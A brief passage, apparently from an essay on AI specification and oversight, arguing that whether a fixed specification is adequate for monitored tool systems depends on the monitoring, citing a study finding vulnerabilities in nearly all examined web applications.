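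He accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for what he calls tool systems, which perform bounded tasks while people monitor them, and reserves his warning for systems that act autonomously. Most of the coding evidence concerns tool systems, and it suggests that whether a specification is adequate depends heavily on the monitoring. The web applications that Deng and colleagues examined had limited purposes, yet nearly all had vulnerabilities, and their owners had put them online. Some owners could not have recognised the flaws even if they had looked.
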